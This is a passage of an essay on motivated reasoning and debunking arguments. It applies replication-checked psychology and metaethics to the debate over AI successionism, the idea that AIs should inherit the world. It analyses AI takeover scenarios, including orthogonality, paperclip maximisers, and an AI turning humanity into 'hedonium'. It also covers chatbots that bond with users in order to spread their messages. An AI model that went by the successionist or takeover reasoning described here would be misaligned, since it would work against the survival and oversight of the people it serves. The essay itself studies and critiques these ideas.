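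Unless the reader visits the ranch, Ruth's claim that her cattle have good lives is testimony. Suppose he starts out thinking it 50% likely. A vet with no stake in the ranch would make the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, so hearing it from the vet should raise the reader's confidence to about 82%, which is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2). Ruth would make it 95% of the time if it were true and 70% of the time if it were false, so her word should raise his confidence only to about 58%. If she were equally likely to make it either way, he should stay at 50%. He should go below 50% only if he thinks she is more likely to make the claim when it is false than when it is true.

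The principle about killing animals rests on intuition. Ruth may find it obvious, but a rancher would probably find it obvious whether or not it was true, so her confidence is poor evidence. A reader who finds it obvious and doesn't care about beef has his own reason to accept it, whatever Ruth's motives are. If he has eaten beef all his life, though, he may share her bias.

He could learn more by applying the principle to people. If parents had a child only so that they could kill it painlessly at twenty, almost everyone would call this murder, even if the child had a good life that it would not otherwise have had. Ruth would have to explain why the principle holds for cattle and not for children. This objection works just as well if she has no motive for her view.

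Motives can easily influence judgments of plausibility, because philosophers have no calculation to tell them which objections are serious and which they can dismiss in a footnote. If Ruth dismisses the objection about children as far-fetched, a reader who knows about the ranch should be slower to agree with her.

She can also mislead readers by leaving things out. Suppose twenty studies have measured the welfare of ranch cattle, and ten found it was good. Ruth accurately describes six of those ten and doesn't mention the other fourteen studies. A reader could check every sentence she wrote, find no mistakes, and still be misled about what the studies found. Even a valid argument doesn't protect readers from this, because they can check only what the author chose to include.

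### Debunking people who disagree

People often dismiss those who disagree with them by calling them biased. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, asks when this is reasonable and how often it really lets someone keep a belief that others reject. As his title suggests, the difficulty is that the person making the charge may also be biased.

Suppose a father dies without a will, and his two daughters disagree about whether he meant the elder to have the house. The elder dismisses her sister's memory of what he said because her sister would gain from being right. But the elder would gain just as much from being right herself. If a stake in the house is enough to discredit a memory, then neither daughter's memory counts as evidence.

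To keep her belief, the elder daughter needs some reason to think her sister is more biased than she is. That is hard to establish, because people tend to rate themselves as less biased than others, a tendency psychologists call the *bias blind spot*. Feeling unbiased is therefore very weak evidence of being unbiased. Letters from the father would be much better evidence, but if she had them, she would have little need to mention her sister's motives.

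In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Dan Kahan, a Yale professor who studies how people's commitments affect their view of evidence, says that even expert scientists are sometimes prone to motivated reasoning. He says this ought to humble us, unless our own motivated reasoning leads us to notice the problem only in people who disagree with us.

### Kunda's evidence and what has happened to it

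Resisting unwelcome evidence does not by itself show that someone's reasoning is motivated. Smokers, for example, were less persuaded than non-smokers by the US Surgeon General's report on the dangers of smoking, but they may already have thought smoking fairly safe. It can be rational to doubt evidence that conflicts with what one already believes, as when an adult's bathroom scales show ten kilos. For years, critics of research on motivated reasoning argued that prior beliefs could explain all of its findings.

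Kunda designed a study in 1987 to deal with this. She had men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, although men who drink a lot of coffee presumably have much the same prior beliefs about it as women who do. The difference also disappeared among women when the article described the risks as mild, which gave the heavy consumers less to fear.

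This is good evidence that wishes affect what people believe, but Kunda couldn't assign people at random to be coffee drinkers, so the women who drank a lot of coffee may have differed from the rest in some other way.

In a later experiment, Kunda and a colleague gave people a detailed description of a study of caffeine and disease. Those with a reason to dislike its conclusion listed fewer strengths in its methods and rated the methods less sound. But they still rated the stronger parts of the study above the weaker ones. They were biased but still read carefully, so careful, detailed criticism doesn't prove that a critic is impartial.

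A wish can even improve someone's reasoning. In another experiment that Kunda describes, people read about a witness who says the car in a hit-and-run accident was a green cab. Suppose the witness is right 80% of the time and 15% of the city's cabs are green. Most people conclude that the cab was probably green, because they ignore how few cabs are green. But out of 100 such accidents, the witness would correctly report 12 green cabs and mistake 17 others for green, so the chance that the cab was green is 12 in 29, or about 41%. People who were asked to answer as the green cab company's lawyer did consider how few cabs are green, and they were right to, even though they had a motive for doing so.

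People also tend to show less bias when they know, before they see the evidence, that they will have to justify their judgments to others. Telling them afterwards has no effect. Even advance notice doesn't reliably prevent bias, since people who try harder sometimes give weight to irrelevant details that others would ignore.

Some of the research that Kunda relied on has held up poorly. She wrote that the "most extensive evidence" came from experiments on *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's behaviour. In a typical experiment, students write an essay in favour of something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. Researchers remind some students that they are free to refuse and instruct the others to write. In the early studies, students who felt free to refuse moved further towards the view they had defended, supposedly because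 they could not otherwise justify defending it.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated an experiment of this kind in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. The original had 30 participants and reported a very large effect, but the replication, with 4,898, found no significant difference in attitude between those who had a choice and those who didn't. Both groups ended up with different attitudes from people who wrote about a neutral topic. That could be because thinking up arguments for a view makes it more convincing, even to someone with no wish to believe it.

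Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the caffeine study. Kunda's general claim doesn't depend on dissonance experiments alone, and Hutmacher and colleagues list research that reports motivated reasoning on subjects from gun control to veganism. But they also say it is still an open question how to tell whether a particular bias comes from motivation or something else. If this is hard for psychologists in a laboratory, where they can control what participants read and compare hundreds of people, it will be much harder for a critic with only one essay.

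### Principles that suit the occasion

Kunda's experiments are mostly about matters of fact. In *The motivated use of moral principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) tested whether people also choose their moral principles to suit the verdict they want. Their cases set *consequentialism*, the view that the right act is the one with the best results, against the idea that some acts are wrong whatever good they do. Utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism.

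In one study, 88 students read about a man who pushes another man in front of a runaway trolley to save 100 people. Half read that the victim was Tyrone Payton and the people saved were in the New York Philharmonic. The others read that the victim was Chip Ellsworth III and the people saved were in the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The researchers expected readers to infer that Tyrone was black and Chip was white. The students then rated whether the sacrifice was justified and whether they agreed with general statements, such as that it is sometimes necessary to let an innocent person die to save more people.

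Liberal students endorsed consequentialism more when Chip was the victim than when Tyrone was, while students who were more conservative answered about the same in both cases. The researchers found the same pattern when they gave 176 people a story about throwing an injured man off an overcrowded lifeboat and changed only the victim's name. They asked some of these people whether they would have answered differently if the victim had been of another race, and 92% said no.

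Conservatives also showed a bias in a study of 144 students about military attacks that would foreseeably kill innocent civilians. Conserv等atives were more willing to accept the deaths for the sake of a greater good when Americans attacked and Iraqis died than when Iraqi insurgents attacked and Americans died. Liberals showed no reliable difference between the two cases.

In a smaller study, 38 students judged both trolley cases. Their answers to the two were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98. Liberals who began with Tyrone rejected the sacrifice in both cases, while those who began with Chip were more favourable to it in both. They seem to have chosen a principle to suit the first case and then applied it to the second. So an author who applies a principle consistently may still have chosen it for the verdict it gave in one case.

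These results are less reliable than they look. In four of the five studies, the probability of getting an effect that large by chance was between about 3% and 5%, just under the usual 5% limit. When studies have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, only about one in nine of their significant results should be that close to the limit, so four out of five is suspicious. The analysis of the study with 38 students also appears to count each student's two answers as independent, though they were nearly the same answer given twice. Correcting this would roughly halve the test statistic, and the result would no longer be significant.

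In the last study, 92 students unscrambled sentences containing either patriotic words like "flag" and "loyal" or words like "diversity" and "equal", then judged the military cases. Those who had read the patriotic words were more willing to accept Iraqi deaths, averaging 4.17 on a seven-point scale against 3.59 for the others. Other laboratories have failed to reproduce some of the best-known results from this method.

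No direct replication of Uhlmann and colleagues' studies seems to exist. The closest may be a 2024 attempt to reproduce an older finding that people judge unfair behaviour more leniently when they or members of their own group are responsible. That attempt failed, according to FORRT's *Moral Hypocrisy*, an entry in a database of replications. It is still very plausible that people sometimes pick principles to suit their politics, but these experiments are weak evidence of how often they do.

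### Professional philosophers and the order of cases

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether professional philosophers, who think about moral principles for a living, are harder to sway than other people. They gave philosophers and two other groups familiar moral problems in different orders. In one problem, Switch, someone diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side track, where it kills one. In another, Push, someone saves the five by pushing a person into the trolley's path. Most people think Push is worse.

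Of the philosophers who saw Switch first, 54% rated the two cases as morally equivalent. The proportion was higher among those who saw Push first. One explanation is that people who have just condemned pushing feel some pressure to condemn switching too, whereas approving of switching does little to make pushing seem acceptable.

The researchers later asked about the *doctrine of double effect*, the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect. The doctrine would justify treating Push as worse than Switch. Among the philosophers who had seen Switch first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, a larger share than among those who had seen Push first. Some philosophers seem to have adjusted a principle to fit judgments that depended on the order of the questions, although many would say that they judge cases by their principles. The effects were about as large among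 philosophers as in the other groups.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, tested whether the philosophers had answered too quickly. They recruited hundreds of academics with graduate degrees in philosophy or other fields, and made some of them wait and consider different versions of each case before answering. This didn't reduce the effect. The effect was also no smaller among people who said they already had a stable opinion on the problem or were experts on it.

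They also tested how wording affects judgment, using a well-known problem about a disease that will kill 600 people. One version offers a choice between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. The other offers a choice between 400 people dying for certain and a one-in-three chance that nobody dies. The options are the same in both versions, but people tend to prefer the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths. Philosophers were no less susceptible to this than other academics.

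These findings have held up better than the others. The 2015 experiment is a successful replication with new participants, though the same researchers ran it. The contrast between cases like Switch and Push is also robust. FORRT's *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* reports that a project involving many laboratories found a very large difference between such cases, 1.35 standard deviations, although the original study found 2.50. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later tested expert ethicists for five biases. They found that some of the biases affected the ethicists, but that the ethicists did slightly better than other people in some cases, so philosophical training may help a little.

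The order in which the philosophers read the trolley cases influenced their judgments without making them want a particular answer. Because that order had nothing to do with the truth, it is enough for a debunking argument. So a critic can have good grounds for doubting an intuition without accusing anyone of wanting a particular conclusion. This applies to readers as well as authors, because a philosophy paper often leads its readers through a series of cases in an order the author chose.

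## Whether an author's values are a bias or a premise

Barnett suspects that many people oppose AI successors out of attachment to the human species. A critic could answer that Barnett defends AI successors out of attachment to utilitarianism. Both may be right about the source of the other's view, but whether that counts against the view depends on what makes a moral claim true. An attachment can stop someone from seeing moral facts, if there are any. But if moral claims depend on what people care about, the attachment may be what makes the claim true for that person.

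### Values as a source of error

*Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. Shafer-Landau (2012), in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, divides it into three claims: that sincere moral judgments express beliefs and not just wishes or feelings, that some of these beliefs are true, and that nobody's attitudes, not even an idealized person's, make them true.

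Realists can still think that attitudes matter morally. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, gives the example of Hitler, who would not have been depraved if he had valued peace and human rights. A realist thinks that the values he did hold made him depraved, and would have done so even if everyone alive had approved of him.

If moral realism is true, values can distort moral beliefs much as wishes distort factual ones. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, describes a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would have admired him just as much for doing the opposite. Someone who has spent a career building AIs might overrate them in the same way. But caring about something can also help a person see it accurately. People who love animals may notice cruelty that others miss. So a realist who accuses an author of bias has to show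 that the author's values lead away from the truth, not just that the author has them.

### Values as what makes a claim true

*Moral subjectivism* is the view that moral claims are true or false relative to someone's attitudes. Barnett appealed to this view when a critic called it careless to impose the risks of AI on humanity just because he personally deemed them acceptable. Barnett replied that for a subjectivist, "all moral decisions are ultimately based on what individuals personally deem acceptable." He doubts that objective morality exists and doesn't see why he would have to follow it if it did, especially if he found his own preferences "more humane and sensible".

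If he's right, "you only believe that because of your values" is true of every moral belief, so it doesn't count against any of them. But the critic also complained that Barnett would impose a risk on other people. Subjectivists can care about this as much as anyone, and Barnett says he gives a lot of weight to people alive now. Those people have their own opinions about which risks they want to run.

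In the discussion of Barnett's 2025 argument, a commenter asked whether he was assuming moral realism. The commenter thought neutrality between humans and AIs would make some sense if there were a deep moral truth that any intelligent being might discover, but he didn't believe in one and thought an arbitrary AI was unlikely to share the values he had chosen. Barnett answered that he isn't a realist either. He said he had argued from impartial utilitarianism because effective altruists so often use it, and that his argument matters only to people who accept that theory.

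This makes his charge of speciesism weaker than it sounds. Suppose an effective altruist says she counts everyone's well-being equally but opposes AI successors without evidence that they would have less of it. Barnett can accuse her of inconsistency. If she then decides she is less of a utilitarian than she thought and simply cares about humans, he has no further argument that she is mistaken. Panickssery already takes roughly this position. A reader who doesn't care how much happiness the universe contains can likewise reject Barnett's conclusion without finding a flaw in his reasoning, but a reader who does care can't dismiss the argument just because Barnett shares that value.

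Subjectivists can still reason badly. A man might want AIs to inherit the world because he thinks they will be happy. If they feel nothing, he is wrong by his own standards, and he may believe they will feel something only because he wants it to be true. He can also be wrong about what he values. He might think he cares about AIs' happiness when he mostly wants to have created something important.

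Nobody has settled which account of morality is right. The forum post *reminder morality is unsolved* complains that people who work on AI alignment seem more confident in their own account than in their views in some other areas of philosophy. A critic who calls somebody's values a bias often relies on such an account without defending it.

### Values as starting points

*Reflective equilibrium* is a method of comparing moral principles with judgments about particular cases, and revising whichever seem less secure until they fit together. Realists can use it to look for moral facts, and subjectivists to work out what they really value. Street thinks ethics has no other method, because we can test a value only against our other values and the ordinary facts.

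Suppose that Maya starts with these beliefs:

1. A being's species alone never makes its interests count for less.
2. People should bring about whichever future contains the most well-being.
3. It would be wrong to let humanity die out to make room for happier AIs.

The second and third beliefs conflict if the AIs would have more well-being in total than humans. Maya considers couples who don't want children. She doesn't think they have to have any, however happy the children would be, so she gives up the second belief and keeps the other two. Her brother starts with the same beliefs but is surer of the second than she is. He decides the couples are doing something slightly wrong, and gives up the third.

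Both used their values as premises, and having those values did not by itself make either of them biased. But if Maya had relied on the second belief whenever it favoured humans over other animals, and dropped it only when it favoured AIs, she would have been exempting one conclusion from a test she applied to everything else.

The method has two weaknesses. Careful people can end up with different views, as Maya and her brother do. And if all our starting points share the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it. Street argues that realists should be very worried about this.

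### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street begins by claiming that natural selection has greatly influenced what humans value. Our ancestors inherited an urge to feed their children, not a belief that parents ought to, and people later put that urge into words and endorsed it. She lists judgments that are common across cultures, such as that survival is good, that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we should repay kindness. People who believed the opposite would have left few descendants. If we had evolved more like lions, men might feel they should kill other men's children, and women might not hold it against them.

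She grants that culture and reflection also shape our values, and that her evolutionary claims are speculative. But if those claims are roughly right, realists have to explain how natural selection relates to the moral facts, and she thinks both possible answers fail.

One answer is that evolution's influence on our values is unrelated to the moral truth. In that case our values are like a boat that sets out for Bermuda but drifts with the wind and tides, and could get there only by luck. A realist may say that we can correct the course through reflection. Street replies that reflection only judges some of our values by others, so if most of them are wrong, we are sorting "contaminated materials with contaminated tools".

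The other answer is that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive moral facts. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and finds a better one. Noticing a fire clearly helps an animal survive, but it is much less clear why noticing an independent moral fact would. Parents who felt that they should look after their children did so, and more of their children survived, whether or not the feeling was correct. This simpler hypothesis also explains why people tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. An ability to perceive moral facts would not explain that tendency if the tendency is wrong, as many people now believe.

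Street concludes that realism about value is false, but not that nothing matters. She argues that creatures began to value things because those that did tended to survive, and that what is good depends on which of our values withstand scrutiny in light of our other values. On this view, it is no coincidence that evolution led us to think breaking a leg is bad and that we are right.

Realists have answers to this. In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) picks a particular normative claim and argues that realists can accept one side of the dilemma if the claim is true and the other if it is false. He thinks that either way, the dilemma adds nothing to the doubts realists already faced about moral knowledge.

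### Debunking both sides

Some philosophers use evolutionary arguments to challenge particular values rather than all values. Jaquet (2021) argues in *Speciesism and Tribalism* that we shouldn't trust the intuition that humans matter more than other animals, because it comes largely from our tendency to favour our own group. He says this tendency evolved for reasons unrelated to moral truth and produces many false moral beliefs, including racist ones. Dale and Saad (2024) apply the same reasoning to AI in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*. If people are biased against digital minds because of whom their ancestors could cooperate with, that bias is no evidence that digital minds matter less.

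This seems to help successionists, but it is uncertain how far evolution explains attachment to the human species. It is easier to see why selection would favour people who cared for relatives and allies than people who cared about all of humanity, which included their rivals. *Is speciesism inevitable?*, an article by the Vegan Society, a campaign group, reports studies by Matti Wilks and her colleagues suggesting that children learn speciesism as they grow up, though the studies did not include infants. Jaquet could reply that children learn which beings are outsiders but are born inclined to favour insiders. Kahane says that an evolutionary debunking argument needs at least a strong innate disposition of this kind.

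The values successionists rely on also have evolutionary causes, which is a worse problem for them. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines partiality but not universal benevolence. Kahane (2014) replies in *Evolution and impartiality* that if the argument against partiality succeeds, we must also give up our conviction that suffering is bad, so if we can defend that conviction, the argument fails.

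The belief that suffering is bad is especially easy to challenge on evolutionary grounds. As Street observes, a creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking would have had few descendants, so evolution would have made us think pain is bad whether or not it is. Shiller's case for artificial successors depends on happiness being good, and Barnett's depends on well-being mattering no matter who has it. If an evolutionary origin is enough to discredit a preference for humans, it also discredits the belief that a happy AI is better than an unhappy one.

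Singer defends universal benevolence by arguing that evolution wouldn't have favoured people who cared equally about everyone, so they must have got there by reasoning. In his 2011 paper, Kahane compares this to telling a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his garden that his garden isn't special and that, if he counts any grass, he should count all the grass in the world. If counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is pointless too. Similarly, if evolution discredits our concern for relatives, extending that concern to strangers and AIs doesn't justify it. An egoist could ask why he should make sacrifices for future machines just because evolution made him soft-hearted.

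The same comparison is a problem for people who want to keep a human future. Their concern for all of humanity may also have grown out of concern for relatives and neighbours, so they can't defend it by saying that evolution favoured only the narrower kind.

A successionist's best reply may be that we know pain is bad because we feel it, whereas we don't feel the superiority of our own species. Street answers by pointing to patients who say, after taking certain drugs, that they have the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. If that sensation is still pain, it's hard to see what is bad about it. If it isn't, then pain is by definition a sensation that we mind, and its badness depends on our attitude. A realist could respond that minding a sensation isn't a moral opinion, and that moral facts need only be independent of opinions. Even if this works, it shows only that pain is bad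 for whoever feels it. Getting from there to caring about other people's pain relies on our concern for others, which evolution also helps to explain.

Kahane points out that these arguments presuppose moral realism, because we can't fault a value for failing to track independent moral facts if there aren't any. Barnett doubts that such facts exist, so he can't use evolution to show that Panickssery's preference for humans is mistaken. She can't use it against his utilitarianism either, unless she first convinces him of realism.

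Dale and Saad describe an exception. On some anti-realist views, what is right for a person depends on what they would accept after reflecting with full information, including information about where their values came from. If Panickssery would stop preferring humans once she learned that this preference and racism have a common cause, the discovery would give her a reason, by her own standards, to give up the preference. But she might not be troubled by it, just as most parents go on loving their children after learning why evolution favoured parental love.

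Dale and Saad also warn about AIs that apply such arguments too widely. An AI that learned to reject speciesism because of its tribal origins might also reject the importance of friends and family. Kahane thinks that if evolution undermines any of our values, it probably undermines very many, including some of the most basic. He suspects that the values that survived would be "more Nietzsche than Singer".

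### Would a superintelligence discover what is right?

Some successionists expect AIs to become our moral superiors. If moral realism is true, one possible reason is that a mind much better than ours at discovering facts might also discover moral facts. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, examines an argument of this kind by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon.

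Müller and Cannon criticize the standard argument that AI threatens human survival. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. Its second, the *orthogonality thesis*, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They object that the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. The first is about an AI that is better than humans at nearly everything, which must include ethics, while the second concerns only skill at achieving a given goal. They argue that an AI that was brilliant at ethics would surely realize that it shouldn't kill everyone to make paperclips, and would change its goal.

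Häggström replies that an AI has to judge a new goal by its current one, which in this case is making paperclips. It would therefore ask whether caring about ecosystems would lead to more paperclips, and would usually find that it wouldn't. It might switch if a stronger AI threatened to destroy it otherwise and promised to maintain 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips in return, but it would still be switching for the sake of paperclips.

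Müller and Cannon also ask why an AI built to win at Go could work out that killing all humans would help it win, but not that killing them would be bad. Häggström answers that intelligence includes avoiding false beliefs, so a more intelligent AI is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. Whether it is true that killing everyone is bad depends on what "bad" means. The claim is false if "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go". It is true if "bad" means "contrary to the Ten Commandments", but the AI could know this without caring.

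Häggström thinks the AI would reliably change its goal only if three things were true:

1. There is an objectively true morality.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
3. Any such agent that learns it will act on it.

He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If the first claim had a 60% chance of being true, and each of the others had a 60% chance given those before it, the chance of all three would be about 22%. Barnett's remark is some evidence against the third claim, since he is an intelligent person who says he might not follow an objective morality if he found his own values more humane.

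The second is also open to doubt. AIs didn't evolve by natural selection, but they could still pick up human distortions from human writing. Street says her dilemma could arise from any cause that shaped our values extensively, if we can explain its influence without mentioning moral facts. AI training may be another such cause.

Häggström admits that his reply is slightly circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable goal of making paperclips, which would be false if all three conditions held. He is sceptical that they do, but thinks we should give them some probability, and so lower our estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe, though not to zero.

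### Converting the universe into pleasure

Even if a superintelligence discovered what was right and acted on it, people might not survive. Häggström discusses a case from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize pleasure minus suffering. An AI that acted on it would turn as much matter as possible into "hedonium", the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are nowhere near the best arrangement, so the AI would kill us all and use our atoms.

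If hedonistic utilitarianism is true but an AI wouldn't adopt it on its own, the AI's designers have to choose between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which AIs turn almost all of the accessible universe into hedonium but leave us a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, where humans and other animals could flourish for billions of years. A hundred billion galaxies would still be used to produce pleasure.

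A hedonist who spared the Milky Way would give up only about one part in a hundred billion of the possible pleasure. But this compromise is available only if people can choose the AI's goals. An AI that strictly followed hedonistic utilitarianism would not spare the Milky Way, since its matter would also produce more pleasure as hedonium. So people who want the Milky Way preserved have to hope that superintelligence does not automatically lead to moral behaviour.

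Someone might refuse to be turned into hedonium even after hearing a good argument for hedonism. If hedonism is objectively true, her wish to live may be distorting her judgment. If subjectivism is true and she cares about more than pleasure, she is not mistaken. If she uses reflective equilibrium, she can treat the case as evidence against hedonism, just as Shiller allows his readers to treat his conclusion as evidence against his premises. She would then have to decide what matters besides pleasure, and whether AIs could have that too.

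## Charges of motivated reasoning on both sides

Critics of successionism have blamed it on guilt, loneliness, money, a desire for religion and the state of San Francisco's streets. Successionists and their allies reply that people who want a human future are prejudiced in favour of their own species. A few of these accusations come with checkable evidence, such as old comments, but many rest only on the accuser's sense of what opponents must be feeling.

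### Kulveit's account of how successionism spreads

Jan Kulveit, who researches the risks of AI, makes the most detailed accusation in his 2025 essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. He asks what makes people pass successionism on, much as a biologist might ask how a gene spreads, and deliberately sets aside whether it is true. He thinks it is "false and dangerous", but leaves his reasons to an appendix.

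Kulveit's explanation starts from *predictive processing*, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and tries to reduce its errors. Some ideas, such as the idea that a certain kind of dark cloud brings rain, catch on because they improve people's predictions. Others catch on because they relieve cognitive dissonance. When many people feel the same discomfort, he expects them to keep recombining old ideas until somebody finds a combination that relieves it. That combination will tend to spread even if it is false or harmful.

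He lists five sources of tension about AI:

1. Most people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic. They build it anyway, and they also want to think of themselves as good.
2. AI may make human work, creativity and achievement obsolete, which is sad to think about.
3. The possibility of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is dreadful to dwell on.
4. People want to be on the winning side, so they feel pressure to welcome whatever looks inevitable.
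5. Centuries of experience have taught people that technology makes life better, and this clashes with the warnings about AI.

A developer can relieve these tensions in ordinary ways, by telling herself that the risk is small, that it's better if good people build AI first, or that she has to be close to the work to make it safe. Kulveit regards successionism as a less common but very thorough solution. If AI is humanity's rightful heir, then the developer is a hero on the right side of history, and the future will be good.

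He doesn't think anyone needs to invent much, because the ideas are already in circulation:

| Idea | One of Kulveit's examples | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Humans aren't worth much | Faggella's tweet that "dumb apes forever" would be a poor ending for life on Earth | Losing humanity seems less tragic |
| AI deserves to inherit | Moravec's "mind children" | Succession seems desirable, or even a duty |
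| Nobody can stop it | The claim by Mechanize's founders that people can only choose whether to hasten it | Obsolescence seems like destiny and not defeat |
| The strong should win | Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which adapts a passage by the Italian Futurist Filippo Marinetti | Power and conquest seem admirable |

The Andreessen example is a poor fit. In the passage Kulveit quotes, Andreessen, a venture capitalist, says humans will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology", which is the opposite of a handover to AI. Kulveit also remarks that more or less all genocidal ideologies have claimed to be inevitable, but he thinks most large ideologies make a similar claim, so it doesn't link successionists to genocidal ideologies in particular.

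Most of Kulveit's account is a charge about comfort and self-image, and the wish to be on the winning side adds a charge about approval. He also describes ideas that spread without anybody wanting them to be true, and here he thinks AIs themselves play a part. If a chatbot claims to be conscious and forms a bond with its user, the user may protect it and help to spread its messages. Companies push the other way, by training their chatbots to seem harmless and content. Kulveit expects the result to be a softer version of successionism, with talk of partnership between humans and AIs and of cosmic evolution. (He thanks three AI models for their comments on his draft.)

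### How well the account fits

Kulveit illustrates his account with quotations, but has no survey or experiment showing that successionists adopted their view to relieve tension. He predicts that the tension will be strongest among people socially close to AI development. Teslo's guess that support for handover is higher inside the AI companies fits this prediction, but support would also be higher there if people who already liked the idea of handover were keener to join. Distinguishing between these explanations would require asking the same people for their views before they joined a company and again a few years later.

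The psychological mechanism is also less well established than Kulveit suggests, since the 39-laboratory replication did not find the expected effect of dissonance on people who wrote an essay against their own opinion. Kulveit could still be right about developers, because a career puts far more pressure on someone than one essay does.

Guilt about building dangerous AI doesn't easily explain the early successionists either. Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, when few people thought AI research was about to end humanity, so a person can arrive at successionism without the tensions Kulveit describes. This doesn't refute Kulveit, who wants to explain why old ideas are spreading now. One reader similarly objected that only a small minority of people both work on AI and accept that it is dangerous. Kulveit's first source of tension doesn't apply to anyone else, including the biologist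 Samuel met at Faggella's symposium.

Another reader objected that many people reach their views about AI by thinking about consciousness and value, and that ignoring this possibility lets us explain away almost any belief. Kulveit answered that he wasn't talking about every belief. He said people accept that they should stop at red lights, for example, because the rule is useful. Successionism interested him because it doesn't help anyone predict what they will observe, control the physical world or cooperate. He also said hardly any philosophers endorse the versions he quotes, and that competent ones see clear mistakes in them. Because questions about value are so hard, he expects people without philosophical training to settle on whatever theory suits the beliefs they already have.

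This reply is more convincing than the talk of prediction errors, but it depends on the arguments for successionism being bad, which is the question he had put aside. If the arguments were good, they would be enough to explain why people accept them. Opposing successionism doesn't help anyone predict what they will observe either, so by that standard we should be equally curious about why people want humanity to continue.

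### Should the arguments come first?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote the top comment on Kulveit's essay. He agreed that people underrate how powerfully ideas spread, but called the essay "probably a small step backwards". He thought it bad form to psychologise opponents before responding to their arguments, and wished Kulveit had written three essays: one explaining how ideologies spread, in terms neutral enough for both sides to accept, one arguing against successionism, and one explaining its appeal. He compared Kulveit's approach to teaching people about cognitive biases by constantly using Republicans as the example. Ngo admitted he had once made a similar mistake, when he introduced a general idea about power in an essay about "wokeness".

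He also said that someone could write a very similar essay about AI safety. Its author could argue that people who warn about AI get to be the heroes who save the world, that they belong to a close community that admires them for it, and that some of them earn a living from donors who share their fears. One of Kulveit's readers mentioned the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that part of the appeal of worrying about AI is the feeling of having a secret insight into something enormously important. The evidence for these charges about self-image, approval and money is about as good as Kulveit's evidence for his, but even if they are true, they don't make AI any safer.

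Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about the "doom memeplex", his name for the cluster of ideas about AI catastrophe. He had notes on it but no draft, and thought others had already covered it well. He defended writing about a single ideology by saying that readers can't see the point of an abstract account. He added that explaining how almost any ideology spreads tends to weaken it, so any example would have annoyed somebody. He accepted that he could have used several examples.

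That last defence is a problem for his essay. If this kind of explanation makes true ideologies less appealing as well as false ones, a reader who feels less drawn to successionism after reading the essay has learned nothing about whether it is true.

Some readers didn't want neutrality. One called the essay a brilliant analysis of how someone in the AI industry can come to want humanity replaced, and said such people endanger everyone else. Another spent an hour turning Kulveit's counter-arguments into slogans, including "IQ before AI" and "Satan was a flatterer too", then remembered Ngo's comment and felt "kinda bad for essentially manufacturing ammunition". Kulveit's own side had thus produced arguments that people might repeat because they are short and funny.

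Kulveit ends by advising readers to pause when they meet a surprisingly elegant way out of the tension about AI, especially one that makes them enlightened or heroic. This advice is sensible, and it applies equally to someone who has recently come to believe that only a few hundred people understand the danger and that she could be one of them.

### San Francisco and the beauty of mathematics

Rudolf Laine, who came up with the parable of the forestier forest, attributes successionism to four cultural influences in an essay on his blog, No Set Gauge.

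The first is San Francisco, which has homeless people in broken wheelchairs but also driverless cars, banners promising miracle technologies and a beautiful bay. Laine thinks this contrast makes it easy to conclude that humans are so fallen that they need replacing.

He also blames a habit of trusting procedures more than people. When something goes wrong, officials are safe from blame if they followed the approved process, but not if they trusted a colleague's judgment. An AI that made every decision would take this to its extreme, and nobody would have to take responsibility for any decision.

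Laine thinks the deepest cause is "neo-Pythagoreanism", his term for an outlook he names after the ancient Greek cult that revered numbers. A child who is gifted at mathematics discovers a world purer and more orderly than the one other people live in, and one that gives real power to those who study it. As an adult, she may start to assume that everything good comes from that world, and that messy human beings are a poor copy of it.

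The last influence on successionists that Laine names is moral progress. Campaigners for women's rights, racial equality and animal welfare all asked people to care about those they had been ignoring. Successionists ask people to do the same for AIs, so their view feels like the next step. Laine admires this tradition and objects only to abstracting so far that actual human lives no longer matter.

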